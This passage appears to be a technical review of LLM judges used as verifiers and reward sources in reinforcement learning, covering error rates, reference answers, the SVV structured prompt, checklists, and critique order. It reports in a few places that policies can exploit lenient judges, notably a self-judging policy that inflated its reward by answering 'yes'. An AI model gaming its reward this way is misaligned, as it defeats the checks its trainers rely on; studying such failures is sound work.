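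In one test on short mathematical answers, an LLM verifier did much worse than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi, citing Cai and colleagues, report that the LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its Youden index was 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same set. If a policy answered 40 of 100 problems correctly, this verifier would accept about 34 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so more than a third of the rewards would go to wrong answers.

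VerifyBench has equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, so a judge's Youden index there is twice its accuracy minus one, which is 0.86 for GPT-4o. The LLM verifier on MATH-500 may have done so much worse because it had no reference answers. Cai and colleagues say the LLM verifier in their training experiments, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, received only the problem and the model's solution. Gupta and Joshi don't specify whether the same set-up produced the error rates, so the 33.6% is weak evidence about larger judges that have a reference.

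### Why judges tend to accept wrong answers

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. Part of their evidence is that most disputed responses are wrong, with 71% wrong in VerifyBench-Hard and about six wrong for every four correct in VerifierBench. This isn't conclusive, because if most of the original 1.45 million responses were wrong, most of the disputed ones could be wrong too, even if the judges were as likely to reject a correct response as to accept a wrong one.

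The scores on the hard set are better evidence. Llama-3.3-70B misjudged 453 of the 1,000 responses. Only 291 of the responses were correct, so even if it rejected all of them, it must have accepted at least 162 of the 709 wrong ones, or 23%. This assumes that it always returned a usable verdict. The real rate is probably much higher, since the model is unlikely to have rejected every correct answer.

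Yan and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that larger models are more likely to accept wrong answers. Within the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the hard set rose with size, from 25.6% at 1 billion parameters to 54.7% at 70 billion. If the larger models accepted more of the wrong answers, accuracy would likely have fallen with size.

Judges that score rubrics also tend to err toward giving credit. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge scoring medical rubrics marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and 6.8% of met criteria as unmet. On science rubrics the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The study treated the verdicts of a panel of stronger models as correct, so it could not detect errors that the panel shared with the weak judge.

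Gupta and Joshi don't report testing any cause of this tendency, but there are some plausible ones. Liu and colleagues found that judges penalise conceptual errors too lightly when a response is fluent. Policies train on well-written text, so their wrong answers usually read as well as their correct ones. A partly correct answer such as B2 also gives a judge several points of agreement and only one of disagreement, and a bare prompt includes no instruction to look for the disagreement. Some judges even accept a response that contains no answer, which a policy can learn to exploit.

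AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, made the opposite error more often. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A reward model outputs a score, so the user must choose the threshold above which a response counts as correct. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so AceMath's errors may partly reflect that choice. The researchers made the wrong responses by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes.

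Prompted judges can be too strict as well. Badshah and Sajjad tested three models on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the judges' majority accepted slightly fewer responses than the human majority, and in the ninth the numbers were equal. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a list of correct values because its order differs from the reference, or an expression because it isn't simplified, even when the order or form shouldn't matter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 87.1% on answers with several values and 78.1% on equations.

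### What a reference answer adds

Before 2024, researchers mostly used LLM judges to choose the better of two responses or to rate one response for qualities such as relevance. When they supplied a reference answer, it was often a single word. Badshah and Sajjad gave their judges full reference answers to free-form questions. Agreement with the human majority, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for individual judges and from 0.72 to 0.96 for the majority of the three judges. Each figure is based on only 100 responses.

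The three models that judged the responses had also written them, and Badshah and Sajjad saw no notable tendency for a model to favour its own. A model could also correctly judge answers to questions it had answered wrongly. Badshah and Sajjad attribute both results to the reference answers.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect by removing the references from VerifyBench. Of the 12 models they tested this way, 11 lost between 5.6 and 19.0 points of accuracy. The other, Llama-3.2-1B, scored below chance with or without references. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which lowered its Youden index from 0.92 to 0.58, close to the LLM verifier's 0.50 on MATH-500. Its lead over Llama-3.3-70B shrank from more than 12 points to about 4, so much of that lead came from using the reference better.

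The accuracy of a judge without a reference answer also depends heavily on which model wrote the response and how hard the question is. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge that could solve the hard problems would probably do better. Even so, a policy that improves during training may start to produce wrong answers that its judge can't recognise.

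However, a judge that faithfully follows an incorrect reference will reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, just as a rule-based checker would. Liu and colleagues found questions whose standard answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct. These had been marked wrong because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

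### One prompt for many kinds of answer

Free-form judging needs much less preparation than rules. A judge can use the same prompt to compare passenger numbers, explanations and chemical names, and it can handle paraphrases that the prompt's writer didn't anticipate. Researchers therefore often use judges to find errors in rule-based checkers, as Xu and colleagues did.

Liu and colleagues had great difficulty finding a single prompt that worked for all 15 of their datasets, because DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on many responses changed with the prompt's wording. They wrote separate prompts for some of the datasets, including one in Chinese for a set of Chinese factual questions. Their annotators also recorded the reason for each label, and Liu and colleagues used these reasons to compile a list of more than 30 recurring kinds of judging error. Many of these errors, such as the one involving the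 unsimplified expression, occur because the prompt didn't specify how to judge such cases.

Adding criteria to the prompt doesn't necessarily help. Badshah and Sajjad also tried a detailed prompt, under which the judges were to accept an answer only if it was literally true and supported by reliable public evidence. Agreement with the human annotators fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With only 100 responses, the drop may be chance, but the criteria also changed the task from checking whether the response matched the reference, as the annotators did, to judging whether a claim was true in general.

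## The structured verbal verification protocol and its test

A bare prompt leaves the judge to decide whether a missing box matters and how much credit a half-right explanation deserves. The structured verbal verification (SVV) prompt settles some of these questions in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote it to train a single model on many kinds of questions about images. Their 44,851 training examples included science problems, financial reports, newspaper pages, infographics, instruction manuals and photographs. They considered fixed rules too brittle for such varied answers.

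### The four steps

In outline, the procedure is:

```
Step 1. Decide the type of the reference answer:
        A  number or mathematical expression
        B  short factual phrase, usually up to five words
        C  letter of a multiple-choice option
        D  sentence or longer explanation

Step 2. Copy the content of \boxed{...} from the response,
        or write "None".

Step 3. Score the response by the rules for that type:
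        A, B  1.0 if it matches the reference, else 0.0;
              subtract 0.1 for a missing or misused box
        C     look up the score in a table
        D     write the reference answer as a full sentence;
              write the answer that the response implies;
              compare the two and grade from 0.0 to 1.0

Step 4. Write a short conclusion, then the final score in a box.
```

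For types A and B, the judge writes out the answer it found, the reference, and whether the two are identical, equivalent or different. A number must have the same value as the reference, though the notation may differ, and a phrase must have the same meaning. The deduction for a missing box cannot take the score below zero, so a wrong answer scores 0 with or without a box.

Type C has its own table of scores:

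| What the response contains | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct letter in a box | 1.0 |
| Correct letter without a box | 0.9 |
| Correct letter in a box, followed by the option's text | 0.7 |
| Correct option's text in a box, without the letter | 0.3 |
| Anything else | 0.0 |

For type D, the judge compares the facts, logic and key information in its two sentences. It gives 1.0 if they mean the same thing in any wording, 0.7 to 0.9 if the differences are minor, 0.4 to 0.6 if some of the key information matches, and 0.1 to 0.3 if there is very little overlap. It gives 0 if they have nothing in common or contradict each other. Under a special rule, if the reference implies that the available material doesn't answer the question, a response that implies the same is correct.

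Wang and colleagues say the protocol is meant to replace a subjective judgment with structured execution. It might work partly because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. If the judge first copies out "9.5 billion" and "9.5 million", it can draw on both when it decides whether they match. A judge allowed to write only TRUE or FALSE has to find the answer, interpret it and compare it before writing its first token.

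### Scoring the airport and bridge responses

Response A3 gives the right passenger figure in words and without a box. A judge that followed the procedure would write something like this:

```
Ground Truth Type: A
Boxed content found: None
Model Answer: roughly nine and a half million
Ground truth: 9.5 million
Match status: Equivalent
Type A/B Score: 0.9
Conclusion: The figure is right, but the box is missing.
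\boxed{0.9}
```

The next table applies the same instructions to all seven invented responses. The scores are what the instructions imply, not recorded output.

| Response | Type | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "9.5 million" in a box | A | 1.0 | Yes |
| A2, "9,500,000" in a box | A | 1.0 | Yes |
| A3, "nine and a half million" in a sentence | A | 0.9 | Yes |
| A4, "9.5 billion" in a box | A | 0.0 | No |
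| A5, the right figure for the wrong year | A | Probably 1.0 | No |
| B1, the correct paraphrase | D | 1.0, or slightly less | Yes |
| B2, the wrong account of the damage | D | 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.0 | No |

All four correct answers score at least 0.9, unless the judge finds a minor difference in B1. B1 loses no points for its missing box, because that deduction applies only to numbers and phrases.

A5 is more of a problem. With the bare prompt, the judge might have detected that the response was about 2018. The SVV procedure directs it to the figure in the box, which matches, and no later step for numbers checks the rest of the sentence. The judge's prompt still includes the question, so it could reject A5, but if it followed the steps exactly, it would accept A5, as the rule-based checker did.

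Wang and colleagues' paper includes a real response much like A3. The question is which of four company logos (Facebook, AWS, Cargo and Manta) do not appear in a set of slides, and the reference is "AWS". Their trained model correctly named AWS in its final sentence but left out the box. This answer would score 0.9 as a short phrase, but a checker that read only boxes would give it 0. Another model answered "AWS and Manta", which should score 0 because Manta does appear in the slides, although the prompt has no explicit rule about extra items.

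### What happens when the judge picks the wrong type

The logo question also shows that misclassifying a question in the first step can make a judge reject a correct answer, even if it carries out every later step perfectly. The question lists four options, so a judge might classify it as multiple choice even though the options have no letters. The correct response, which has neither a letter nor a box, would then fall under "anything else", and its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.

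Types A and B are scored the same way, so classifying "9.5 million passengers" as a phrase instead of a number should make no difference. Confusing a phrase with a sentence is more serious, because only sentences can earn partial credit. The boundary between the two is also vague, since the prompt describes phrases as "typically" five words or fewer.

Length is sometimes a poor guide to the rules an answer needs. "Not answerable" is two words, so it counts as a phrase, but the special rule for unanswerable questions is in the instructions for sentences. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), which presents a method for improving a verifier by studying its recurring errors, gives an example from corn genetics. The reference is the genotype AaCCRr and the response is AaCCrr, which is wrong because of one lower-case letter. SVV would probably treat the genotype as a short phrase and have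 the judge look for equivalent meaning, but the judge needs to compare the symbols one by one. It is also unclear whether a reference that lists several values is a number, a phrase or a sentence, and the prompt has no rule for a response that gets only some of them right.

The type depends only on the reference, so a researcher could choose it once for each question and store it, but in SVV the judge chooses it again for every response. When GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, the judge classifies the same reference eight times. At a temperature above zero, it could classify the reference differently each time and so apply different rules to responses in the same group.

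Even when the judge chooses the right type, the number branch has no instructions about missing units or rounding. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, a question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the response is 6.79. Their rule accepts the bare number, but only because the question specifies the unit and the response ends in a single number. In another of their examples, 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π differ in an exact calculation but may count as equal in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. An SVV judge has to decide such cases without guidance, as does a judge with a bare prompt.

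### Format, partial credit and the training reward

For a number or phrase, a score of 0.9 means the answer is correct but the box is missing. For a sentence, it means the content differs slightly from the reference. A researcher who sees only the final scores can't tell these cases apart.

The multiple-choice table mixes format and correctness even more. A response that adds the correct option's text after the boxed letter loses 0.3, three times the penalty for leaving out the box. It also fits the description for a full score, since its boxed letter is correct, so the judge has to decide which row applies. A response that boxes the correct option's text earns only 0.3, although a person would normally accept it. These penalties make sense for teaching a model to follow a fixed format, but the resulting scores are a poor measure of whether it knows the answer.

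Even the 0.1 deduction can matter a lot in training. Suppose seven of eight responses score 1.0 and the eighth is correct but has no box, so it scores 0.9. GRPO's usual formula gives the eighth response an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were wrong and scored 0. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Wang and colleagues' training, its advantage would be −0.09 for the missing box and −0.88 for a wrong answer.

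The instructions for sentences still require judgment. Under the scale, a judge could give B2 0.5 because the flood is right, or 0 because a cracked deck contradicts the reference. The prompt doesn't define "key information", and unlike in *LF-VideoQA*, the judge doesn't check a list of claims prepared in advance. Writing the reference as a full sentence adds little when it already is one. If the reference is a paragraph, condensing it to a sentence may remove the detail that the response got wrong.

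Partial credit also fits poorly with the rest of Wang and colleagues' training method. The method defines a failed response as one with an outcome score of 0, and treats it differently depending on whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly about it. With a score of 0.5, B2 would be wrong but wouldn't count as failed. The paper doesn't mention a threshold that would resolve this.

### Following the steps and imitating them

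Because a judge model only imitates a program, it can write "Match status: Equivalent" without having made a careful comparison.

*Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, 2026) compared whether models appeared to follow a procedure with whether they carried it out. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and included the 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues used as their judge. Yin gave them a seven-step procedure for checking claims, which included predicting a result, carrying out a check and confirming it by another method. Each of the three tasks described a flawed report. One was a satisfaction survey that only 0.32% of an app's users had answered, most of them daily users.

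All 60 responses that the four larger models wrote with the procedure contained at least one of the sections that Yin looked for, compared with none of the 60 written without it. The models carried out a diagnostic check in only one response in each group. In the response written with the procedure, the 14-billion-parameter model calculated a confidence interval for the average satisfaction score and got it slightly wrong. Even a correct interval would not have addressed the survey's real flaw, the overrepresentation of daily users.

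Under Yin's strict criterion, a response that pointed out a serious flaw in a report got no credit unless it ran the right kind of check. Two AI models rated the responses, and of the 60 with the procedure, one rater initially credited six and the other only one. These results suggest that the right headings in a judge's output are weak evidence that it carried out the steps. They don't show that an SVV judge skips its steps, partly because copying an answer from a box is much easier than designing a statistical check.

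The same study found that models do not always obey an explicit condition. Yin told the models to ask for missing information and to give no conclusions until they had it. When a model asked, it received an automatic reply saying that no more information was available and that it should complete the task anyway. The 14-billion-parameter model received this reply in 12 of 15 cases and gave an analysis or advice in all 12. The 7-billion-parameter model kept asking and gave no conclusions in 11 of 15 cases, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 5. The reply conflicted with the original instruction, which makes the failures easier to excuse, but larger models did not reliably comply better.

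SVV's written steps do make errors easier to trace than a lone FALSE would, because a reader can see whether the judge wrote down the wrong type or copied the wrong number.

### The test on 273 pairs

To test SVV, Wang and colleagues selected 273 pairs of model responses and reference answers from their training and test sets. Human experts labelled each response correct or incorrect.

| Kind of response | Number | Label |
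|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 61 | Correct |
| Same meaning in different words | 83 | Correct |
| Subtle error | 79 | Incorrect |
| Mixture of true and false facts | 50 | Incorrect |

The test compared three verifiers. The rule-based checker combined exact matching, keywords and regular expressions. The other two used Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B as the judge. With the bare prompt, the judge had to output TRUE if the response was semantically equivalent to the reference and FALSE otherwise. With structured verbal verification (SVV), it received the full procedure. Consistency means that all five runs at a temperature of 0.7 agreed.

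| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 67.0% | 58.7% | 100.0% |
| Bare prompt | 79.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| SVV | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.3% |

The paper doesn't report how many errors of each kind the verifiers made, but the numbers of correct and incorrect pairs make it possible to work them out. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the formula for F1 becomes

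$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the rule-based checker, an accuracy of 67.0% means 183 right verdicts and 90 errors, so FP + FN = 90. An F1 of 58.7% then requires 64 true positives. As 144 responses were correct, the checker must have rejected 80 of them, and the other 10 errors were false positives. The same calculation for each verifier gives:

| Verifier | Correct responses accepted (of 144) | Incorrect responses accepted (of 129) | Precision | Youden index |
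|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 64 | 10 | 86% | 0.37 |
| Bare prompt | 133 | 46 | 74% | 0.57 |
| SVV | about 139 | about 17 | 89% | 0.83 |

These counts are calculated from rounded percentages and are not published results. For SVV, 140 and 18 would fit those percentages equally well. The calculation also assumes one verdict per pair. If Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over the five runs, the counts are approximate averages.

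SVV made 35 fewer errors than the bare prompt, including about 29 fewer false acceptances. The bare prompt accepted 36% of the incorrect responses, while SVV accepted about 13%. SVV had little room to improve on the correct responses, because the bare prompt already accepted 92% of them.

Copying out the answer may explain part of the improvement, because it separates the answer from the text around it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, the reference is "Yes" and the response gives a long explanation before concluding "No". The explanation could sway a judge, but a judge that first wrote down the final answer would then compare only "No" with "Yes".

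The counts don't quite match the paper's description of the rule-based checker. Wang and colleagues say it had high precision, but its precision was slightly lower than SVV's. They also say it failed on all the rephrased answers, but it accepted 64 correct responses and only 61 responses in the test were exact matches, so it accepted at least three rephrased ones. If it accepted all 61 exact matches, it judged 122 of the other 212 pairs correctly, fewer than the 129 it would have judged correctly by rejecting them all. Its keyword rules may have caused the false acceptances, since a subtly wrong answer can contain all the right keywords.

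SVV's 92.3% consistency corresponds to 252 of the 273 pairs, which leaves 21 on which at least one run disagreed. The bare prompt's 78.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number of pairs, since 214 would be 78.4% and 215 would be 78.8%. Wang and colleagues may have left out a few unusable replies, or the figure may contain a small mistake. Either way, the gap between the two methods would remain large.

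### What could explain the improvement

The 12.8-point difference in accuracy is more than four standard errors, even if one treats the two results as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear that the procedure's structure caused the difference.

The bare prompt required an immediate TRUE or FALSE, while SVV had the judge write several lines before its score. A language model often does better on a difficult comparison when it can reason in writing, in whatever form, so SVV's advantage could have come mostly from the extra reasoning. The test needed another version in which the same judge reasoned freely at about the same length and then gave a verdict.

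The SVV prompt also includes an example of two equivalent numbers and an instruction to consider core facts and logical equivalence, both missing from the bare prompt. Testing the bare prompt with this guidance added, but without the prescribed steps, would have shown how much the steps themselves contributed.

The scoring scales also differed. Human experts labelled each response correct or incorrect, but SVV gives graded scores, and the paper doesn't explain how Wang and colleagues converted them. This matters especially for the 50 responses that mixed true and false facts. The judge had to choose between TRUE and FALSE under the bare prompt, but under SVV it could give such a response 0.5, which a threshold of 0.7 would reject. Some of the reduction in false acceptances might therefore come from having a middle score, which a bare prompt could also offer. A threshold of 1.0 would wrongly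 reject every correct number without a box.

The conversion can also hide inconsistency. If the same response scored 0.7 in one run and 0.9 in another, both scores would produce the same verdict under a threshold of 0.7, so the 92.3% could hide much variation in the scores. A training algorithm that used the graded scores directly would be exposed to that variation.

The choice of test pairs probably favoured SVV. The experiment's stated aim was to prove that SVV is more accurate and reliable than ordinary prompting. Wang and colleagues selected the pairs themselves, some from their training data, and included subtle errors because standard judges often miss them. They don't report whether they had seen these pairs while writing the procedure. If they adjusted its rules after seeing these or similar pairs, the results would overstate how well it works on new ones. They also report no measure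 of agreement between the experts who labelled the responses.

There are also no separate results for numbers, phrases, options and sentences. The 61 exact matches are easy for any verifier, and their reference answers are probably short. The published figures don't rule out that SVV gets most of its accuracy from short answers and does much worse on explanations like the one about the bridge, where the judge has to choose a grade.

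All the SVV results come from one judge, Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, which is weak by current standards. A stronger model may already separate the answer from the explanation and check the units without instructions, in which case a procedure would help less. A much weaker one may be unable to follow it. In Yin's study, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, produced none of the expected sections in 15 attempts. (Wang and colleagues also trained models with SVV and with an ordinary LLM judge, but that comparison measures more than the accuracy of the verdicts.)

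### The closest independent comparison

No other research group seems to have published a test of the SVV prompt. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer and stronger OpenAI model, to judge a much larger set of 8,295 labelled responses from four benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's official prompt with a single prompt for all four, which had separate sections for the judge's role, its rules, the steps to follow and the required output. GPT-5.5 had developed the single prompt by analysing recurring errors in a separate set of 5,000 examples.

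| Benchmark | Official prompt | Prompt with rules and steps | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.30% | 96.20% | −0.10 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.29% | 90.49% | +0.20 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.76% | 86.80% | +0.04 |
| VerifierBench | 90.77% | 91.66% | +0.89 |
| Average | 91.03% | 91.29% | +0.26 |

Across all the responses, the prompt with rules and steps produced only about 26 more correct verdicts. Nearly all of the improvement came from VerifierBench, and Zhao and colleagues call the overall improvement small and mixed. They gained far more, another 1.76 points on average, by adding code that decided the clearer cases before they reached the judge.

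The contrast with SVV's 12.8 points is large, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The official prompts may already have included useful instructions, so they were probably harder to improve on than Wang and colleagues' one-line question. GPT-5.4-Mini also started with fewer mistakes, and some of its apparent mistakes may not have been real. When Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between their final verifier and the benchmark labels, they attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions and 27 to the verifier.

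A more important difference for SVV is that Zhao and colleagues' prompt listed steps, but the judge output only CORRECT or INCORRECT. The experiment therefore tested whether a judge benefits from reading rules and steps, not whether it benefits from writing down the result of each step. If the benefit comes from writing, the gain should be small here and larger in Wang and colleagues' test.

A weaker judge might also have benefited more from the rules. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the same prompt, and it averaged 89.31% on the four benchmarks, less than two points behind GPT-5.4-Mini. They didn't report its accuracy with the official prompts, so we can't tell how much the rules helped it.

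## Which parts of a judging protocol matter

The SVV prompt has the judge write before it scores, tells it what to write, and replaces a true-or-false verdict with a graded score for some answers. Other researchers have varied such choices separately, mostly on tasks that use a rubric or checklist instead of a reference answer. The ideas are older than SVV. *G-Eval* (2023) had GPT-4 work through written evaluation steps before giving a score, and *CheckEval* (2024) broke the evaluation into a checklist of yes/no questions.

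### Splitting the judgment into criteria

Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". A holistic judge gives one verdict on the whole response, while a checklist judge decides separately whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether they are about Paris, and whether the response avoids the word "travel".

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, compared the two as training rewards. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight questions. A judge model then saw the instruction, the response and one question at a time, and had to answer only "yes" or "no". The reward, which Dash and colleagues call a soft reward, was the share of questions answered "yes", so a response that met two of the three requirements about Paris would earn 2/3.

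A program can check the requirements in the chosen prompts, and its results serve as true labels for measuring the judges' errors. The table compares verdicts on whole responses with verdicts on single requirements.

| Judge | Verdict on | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Whole response | 47.7% | 33.8% | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | One requirement | 87.3% | 28.3% | 0.59 |
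| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole response | 55.2% | 29.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One requirement | 86.0% | 28.8% | 0.57 |

This comparison makes the checklist look better than it is, because a response is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. If a response had three requirements and GPT-OSS-20B's errors on them were independent, the model would answer "yes" to all three for only 67% of correct responses, and for 22% of responses that missed one. The Youden index would then be 0.45, still far better than 0.14.

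Some of the holistic judge's apparent errors may also be reasonable verdicts. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books and a required closing phrase. The program checks only the number of items and the phrase, while a judge might reject *1984* because it classifies the book as political fiction.

Splitting the judgment has two effects on the reward. Averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but partial credit rewards responses that should fail. Let $S$ be 1 if a response meets all $K$ requirements and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar J$ be the average of the judge's $K$ verdicts. The expected squared error of the reward is

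$$E\big[(\bar J - S)^2\big] = \big(E[\bar J] - S\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\bar J)$$

If the errors are independent, the variance is at most $1/(4K)$, so it shrinks as the checklist grows, but the first term doesn't. The next table gives the total for three requirements, calculated from GPT-OSS-20B's measured error rates and again assuming independent errors.

| Requirements met | Error of one holistic verdict | Error of the checklist average |
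|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The checklist is much better on correct responses but worse on near misses, which it gives an average reward of 0.68. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. An answer with two of three bullet points correct may deserve some credit, but a bridge report that gets the flood right and the damage wrong is still wrong.

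In training, the benefit of checklists depended on the judge. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it reached 84.2% with checklists and 80.8% with holistic verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, holistic verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. This fits the view that splitting the judgment into a checklist mainly helps a judge whose holistic verdicts are noisy. However, each score after training is the best of several runs with different learning rates, and on 541 prompts even a gap of 3.4 points could be partly chance.

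The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the judge. After 200 training steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy scored 75.1% with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Switching to the larger judge raised the score with DeepSeek-R1's checklists by only 1.6 points. A bad checklist might include a question that the prompt never implied, such as whether the response is engaging, or combine two requirements in one question.

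Dash and colleagues also tried replacing the separate judge with the policy itself, which answered the checklist questions about its own responses. Since training changed the policy and the judge together, the model could raise its reward by answering "yes" more often. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Adding labelled examples for the judge and a penalty for "yes" verdicts on failed responses prevented this collapse, but the best score was only 77.0%.

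### Critique before or after the verdict

SVV and most step-by-step prompts have the judge write its reasoning before its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether this order is best for judging responses against rubrics. The judge decided whether a response met one criterion, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

The reward was the usual weighted rubric score, which is the points for the criteria the judge considered met divided by the total positive points. When the judge gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, the response earned the matching fraction of the criterion's points.

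Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, with eight responses per prompt, to train two small policy models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on about 17,000 medical questions or 16,000 science questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B, a weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two medical and two science test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets make 16 comparisons for each choice of protocol, but the comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy was graded on two of the test sets.

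Putting the verdict first gave the best policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons and tied for the best in two more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's critique may contain a mistake that then skews its verdict, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

The published standard deviations across repeated runs allow a rough test of this explanation. The table shows how often each order gave the better policy, and how often the gap was larger than the sum of the two standard deviations.

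| Judge | Verdict first better | Equal | Critique first better | Gaps larger than both deviations combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5, all for verdict first |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1, for critique first |

Putting the verdict before the critique helped only with the weak judge, as expected if the anchoring explanation is right. The largest gap was on a science test, where the smaller policy scored 0.346 with the verdict first and 0.302 with the critique first. The order made little difference with GPT-OSS-20B, but that model can reason before it starts its formal output. If it did so here, the order of the two fields would matter less anyway.

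But anchoring on an early critique can't be the whole explanation. If it were, leaving out the critique should help as much as moving it to the end, since the verdict comes first in both cases. With Qwen2.5-3B, leaving it out did better than the critique-first order in only four of eight comparisons and worse in three. Verdicts followed by a critique did at least as well as verdicts alone in all eight. Perhaps asking the judge to justify its verdict afterwards changes the verdict, or the remaining difference is noise.

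Zhang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy directly, on responses collected during training. They treated the majority verdict of three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2) as correct. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. It accepted more of the met criteria than critique-first judging did, but also more of the unmet ones.

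In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. This higher agreement is weak evidence of careful judging, because a model that has already given its verdict can write the critique to justify it.

In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B was both policy and judge. Scores were higher with the verdict first in three of four comparisons, but by less than 0.01 each time, and they were 0.035 lower in the fourth. The average score was slightly higher with the critique first.

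These results don't necessarily count against SVV's order. A critique contains opinions about the response, while SVV's judge begins by copying out the answer and the reference, so it has fewer chances to make a persuasive mistake. SVV's judge was also larger than Qwen2.5-3B, with 14 billion parameters.

### True-or-false verdicts and graded scores

When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the trained policy scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. These included seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B. The gap was larger than both standard deviations combined in five comparisons, and training with ratings gave the higher score in four of those.

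Ratings likely help by producing fewer ties. Suppose a rubric for the bridge question gives four points for the cause and six for the damage. With true-or-false verdicts, B2 scores 0.4 because it names the flood but gets the damage wrong. A response that mentions only the flood also scores 0.4, so GRPO treats the two the same. With ratings, a judge might give B2 two out of ten on damage for at least mentioning it, which would raise its score to 0.52. That would break the tie, but arguably in favor of the worse response, since B2 adds a false claim.

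Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight training settings, but fewer ties didn't reliably lead to a better policy. In one medical setting with GPT-OSS-20B, verdicts without critiques gave all eight responses the same reward in 38.8% of groups over the first 80 training steps, compared with 6.2% when a critique came first. The two policies still finished almost level, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. With the weak judge, the critique-first order had the fewest ties in every setting but produced worse policies than the verdict-first order.

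If the judges followed the published prompts, this comparison changed the order as well as the scale, because the rating came before its explanation and the true-or-false verdict came after one. A fairer comparison uses true-or-false verdicts that also come before the critique. On the published averages, ratings then do better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and in none of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. A finer scale seems to help only if the judge is good enough to use it.

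Ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, but more accurate in three of four with Qwen2.5-3B. Ratings appeared more stable when Zhang and colleagues repeated the same call five times, but their measure is more lenient for ratings because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement and a change from true to false as no agreement. A judge that always answered 5 would be perfectly stable and score at least 50% on their accuracy measure.

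### One criterion per call or several

Checking each criterion in a separate call takes ten calls per response for a rubric with ten criteria. When Zhang and colleagues put the whole rubric into one call, the trained policy scored lower than with separate calls in 10 of 16 comparisons. In six of those 10, the gap was larger than both standard deviations combined. The single call did better in the other six comparisons, but never by that much.

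Performance declined most with the weak judge, Qwen2.5-3B, which became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list. In science training with this judge, the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, neither share rose by more than about three percentage points.

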